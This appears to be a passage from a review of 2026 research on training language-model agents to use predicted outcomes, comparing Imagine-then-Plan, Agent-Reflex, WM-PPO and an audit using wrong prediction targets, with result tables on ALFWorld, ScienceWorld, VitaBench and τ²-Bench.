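The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The counts follow from the percentages and the 140 test games.

| Agent | Success rate | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, without forecasts | 19.3% | 27 |
| Prompted Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4% | 58 |
| Imitation only, without forecasts | 70.7% | 99 |
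| Trained Imagine-then-Plan, without the reinforcement stage | 71.4% | 100 |
| Trained Imagine-then-Plan | 88.6% | 124 |

The trained agent solved 66 more games than the prompted one, but only part of that gain could come from better use of outcomes. An agent trained by imitation without forecasts already solved 41 more games than the prompted agent, and adding imagined futures to the supervised training gained only one more. Reinforcement learning added the other 24. Some of those may reflect better use of the forecasts, but Liu and colleagues did not run the same reinforcement stage without forecasts, so practice alone might have produced many of them.

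Swapping the world model gives better evidence that training changed how the agent treats forecasts. When the forecasts came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no training on ALFWorld, the prompted agent did noticeably worse, while the trained agent's performance fell much less. The trained agent may have learned to discount poor forecasts, and it may also have relied less on forecasts because it could already choose good actions without them.

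Training a model to write its own forecasts carries a different risk. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found that a 2-billion-parameter model trained on examples of lookahead learned what a forecast looks like without learning to predict. They call this the format-capability gap. Their remedy starts earlier, with a large collection of recorded runs into which they insert summaries of what happened later and estimates of the chance of success. A smaller set of examples then teaches the format. In a final reinforcement stage, the model earns a reward when events it predicted actually occur, and another for a well-judged confidence q:

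confidence reward = I − (q − I)²

The reward depends on the model's confidence and on whether it solves the task. A confidence of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure, while a confidence of 0.3 gives −0.09 after a failure. With this method, the model must learn what happens next before it learns to present that knowledge. The method beat the other training methods that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared on search and mathematics tasks.

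### Practising recovery from real failures

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models more directly to change course. They built 557 environments with databases and working tools, and made a fifth of the tool results fail in ways copied from real error messages, such as timeouts and missing permissions. Nine models attempted tasks in these environments. An analysing model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules, such as checking that a record changed after an update.

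For each failed attempt, the program returns to the first mistake, adds the matching rule to the prompt and lets Qwen3-8B continue. If the continuation solves the task, it becomes a training example with the rule removed from the prompt, so Qwen3-8B has to learn to follow the rule without seeing it. Other examples come from restarting the task or adding a correction from a simulated user.

Reinforcement learning follows, with a quarter of the attempts in failing environments. The program also compares the probability of the model's own words with and without the relevant rule in the prompt, and mainly reinforces the words that the rule makes more likely.

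The table compares the result with other methods on the same base model. VitaBench has the longest tasks, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service with a user who also takes actions.

| Method | VitaBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 11.4 | 26.2 |
| Reflexion | 6.8 | 34.5 |
| ExpeL, which retrieves lessons from earlier tasks | 7.3 | 33.6 |
| Agent-R, trained on corrected runs | 7.3 | 30.6 |
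| EnvScaler, trained in working environments without recovery rules | 15.8 | 37.9 |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5 | 62.1 |

Reflexion and ExpeL, which only add text to the prompt, helped on τ²-Bench but scored below their own base model on VitaBench. Dong and colleagues explain that a tool can return a wrong result that looks fine. The prompt then contains no evidence against the failed plan, so the model's critique tends to repeat it. However, Agent-R, which is trained on corrections, fell just as far, so such training doesn't prevent the loss by itself. Agent-Reflex scored only 1.7 points higher than EnvScaler on VitaBench.

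Tests with added noise show how much of the improvement is specific to recovery. When tools or users misbehaved in τ²-Bench, Agent-Reflex kept 74% of its normal score and the untrained model kept 77%. The trained model scored much higher in both conditions, but it was no more robust in relative terms. In VitaBench, it kept 70% and the untrained model only 39%. (The noisy tests use a stricter score, which lowers all four percentages.)

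The ablation also allows for causes of the improvement other than the recovery examples, which continue from a mistake. Without them, the score in the noisy τ²-Bench fell from 45.9 to 41.3, still about twice the untrained model's 20.2. Working in hundreds of environments probably taught the model much about tools in general, so its knowledge and habits improved together.

Models can also learn to revise too much. Tian and colleagues' drawing model tended to make its best drawings worse when it revised them. Agent-Reflex guards against this by including successful runs that needed no correction in its training data. Its simulated user also sometimes gives bad advice, so the model doesn't learn to accept every objection.

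### Judging outcomes only during training

A model can also learn from predicted outcomes without seeing any when it acts. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses WM-PPO, an extension of the reinforcement learning method PPO, to train models this way. PPO trains a critic alongside the agent. The only reward in the paper's tasks is 1 for success at the end, so the critic estimates the agent's chance of success from a given state.

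At each step of a main training game, the agent samples four actions and executes the first. A world model, trained on the agent's own experience, predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and the critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted state. Training then makes the action with the highest estimate more likely and the others less likely. Each sampled action k receives the training signal

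Aₖ = w × (zₖ − z̄)

where zₖ is 1 for the preferred action and 0 for the others, and z̄ is the average of the four. If one of four samples is the preferred action, it gets +0.75w and the other three get −0.25w each. The average of the four estimates also serves as a training target for the critic's estimate of the current state.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, depends on how reliable such preferences have been. To measure this, the program returns to random points in a game, takes a different action and plays on to the end. It groups these real comparisons by how far apart the critic's estimates were, and calculates

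w = n/(n + 40) × g/0.05

for each group, cutting off values below 0 and above 1. Here n is the number of comparisons, and g is the share in which the preferred action alone succeeded minus the share in which it alone failed. With 160 comparisons, of which the preferred action won 12, lost 8 and tied the rest, g is 0.025 and w is 0.4.

After training, the agent acts without the world model or the critic. WM-PPO therefore improves the action the agent first plans but doesn't teach it to revise that plan. For example, in ALFWorld tasks that require heating, cooling or cleaning an object, the agent put the object away too early in 17% of the games in which it had picked it up, compared with 41% after ordinary PPO.

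The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs. All versions below the first row include the extra branches played from the middle of games.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| Extra branches only | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Candidates scored directly, without predicted outcomes | 84.4 | 46.1 |
| Candidates scored by their predicted outcomes | 88.4 | 47.2 |
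| The same, with the scores also training the critic (WM-PPO) | 87.5 | 52.9 |

In ALFWorld, the extra branches accounted for 15 of the 24 points that separate WM-PPO from PPO. Scoring predicted outcomes instead of actions added 4.0 points there and 1.1 in ScienceWorld, which is less than the variation between runs. Using the scores to train the critic as well made no clear difference in ALFWorld but added almost 6 points in ScienceWorld. PPO training started from 27.0% in ALFWorld, so practice without forecasts can add a great deal. Imagine-then-Plan does not compare its method with this kind of practice.

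A separate experiment gives the clearest evidence that the content of the predictions matters. Gao and colleagues took a partly trained agent and updated it once on 500 recorded games, rewarding the actions that the world model and critic ranked highest. Its success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. In a comparison run with the same games and number of updates, rewarding the action the agent had proposed most often left the success rate at 56.9%.

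They also used the critic to choose among four actions during play, which separates the effect of knowing the environment from the effect of judging states well. Picking the most frequent action gave 56.9%. When the critic chose using forecasts from an untrained world model, this rose to 61.7%. Training the world model raised it to 66.4%, and replacing the forecasts with the true next states gave 70.4%. A critic trained on real results was therefore useful even with mediocre forecasts, and training the world model added about as much again.

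The method is expensive to train. For a similar amount of real interaction, it used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO.

### Training on the wrong outcomes

If learning to predict outcomes makes an agent better, learning to predict the wrong outcomes should not. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this by doing during training what Chen and Chen's shuffled notes did at the moment of choice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B only to predict the next observation and then measured how well it acted. The versions differed in how the model earned its reward:

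- With true targets, it earned 1 if its prediction was similar enough to the real next observation, and 0 otherwise.
- With mismatched targets, the scoring was the same, but the target came from a different step in the data.
- With coin flips, there was no target, and the reward was 0 or 1 at random.

The table shows the results in ALFWorld, in percent, when the prompt listed the permitted actions.

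| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Failed commands | Steps spent in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 24.7 |
| True targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.3 | 2.1 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 19.5 | 1.9 |

Training on mismatched targets made the model much worse at predicting but preserved 89% of the gain in single attempts, while training on coin flips preserved 73%. When the prompt did not list the permitted actions, true targets had the lowest success rate, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched targets and 14.3% for coin flips.

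Correct targets may still have some value. In a further control, Che and colleagues kept the scores but shuffled them among the model's predictions for the same input. With the list of actions, this lowered success by 8.9 points for true targets and by 2.8 for mismatched ones. The exact differences are uncertain, because each condition appears to come from a single trained model, and Gao and colleagues' three PPO runs differed by up to 18 points in ALFWorld. The rise from 11.5% to more than 30% in all three conditions is much more certain.

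Training probably produced part of that jump just by teaching the model to format its commands correctly. The untrained model's commands failed on 63% of its steps, sometimes because the program could not read them.

The share of steps in which the model proposed an action in its reasoning and then dropped it also rose from 6.0% to 11.7%, both with true targets and with coin flips. A language model labelled the steps, and reviewers confirmed only 40 of 60 such cases. Still, the result suggests that a model can come to reconsider more often without learning anything new about the environment.

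### Which claims the audit weakens

The audit matters most for the world-modeling version of Early Experience. The paper attributes this version's gains to a better understanding of the environment, but it has no control with wrong next states. Che and colleagues did not test this method, and their result may not fully carry over. They started from a model whose commands mostly failed, while Zhang and colleagues compared their method with imitation, which already solved about 80% of the games and left fewer formatting errors to fix. The gains over imitation therefore stand, but their cause is uncertain. The cause is somewhat clearer for the self-reflection version, because explanations written without outcomes made performance worse.

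The audit tested a version of one step in COMAP, the method that trains a model to revise its drafts. In this step, the model learns to forecast better from a copy of itself that can see the real next observation. In the audit's version, success rose from 11.5% to 29.3% when the copy saw the true observation and to 26.7% when it saw a mismatched one.

It is less informative about Imagine-then-Plan, whose agent reads the forecasts when it acts, or about Agent-Reflex, which rewards recovery rather than prediction. Imagine-then-Plan needs reinforcement learning without forecasts as its control, and Agent-Reflex needs recovery rules from the wrong environment.

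WM-PPO is the least affected. Its agent never learns to predict observations, and the test on recorded games showed that the same updates with uninformative labels had no effect. Gao and colleagues also found, in agreement with the audit, that adding next-observation prediction to the agent's own PPO training raised success to 85.4% in ALFWorld but produced 35.6% in ScienceWorld, slightly below PPO alone.

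None of these studies trained a model to revise its draft actions using forecasts of other actions' outcomes. If such a model improved as much as one trained with forecasts for its own drafts, it would have learned to reconsider its drafts but not to use their predicted outcomes.
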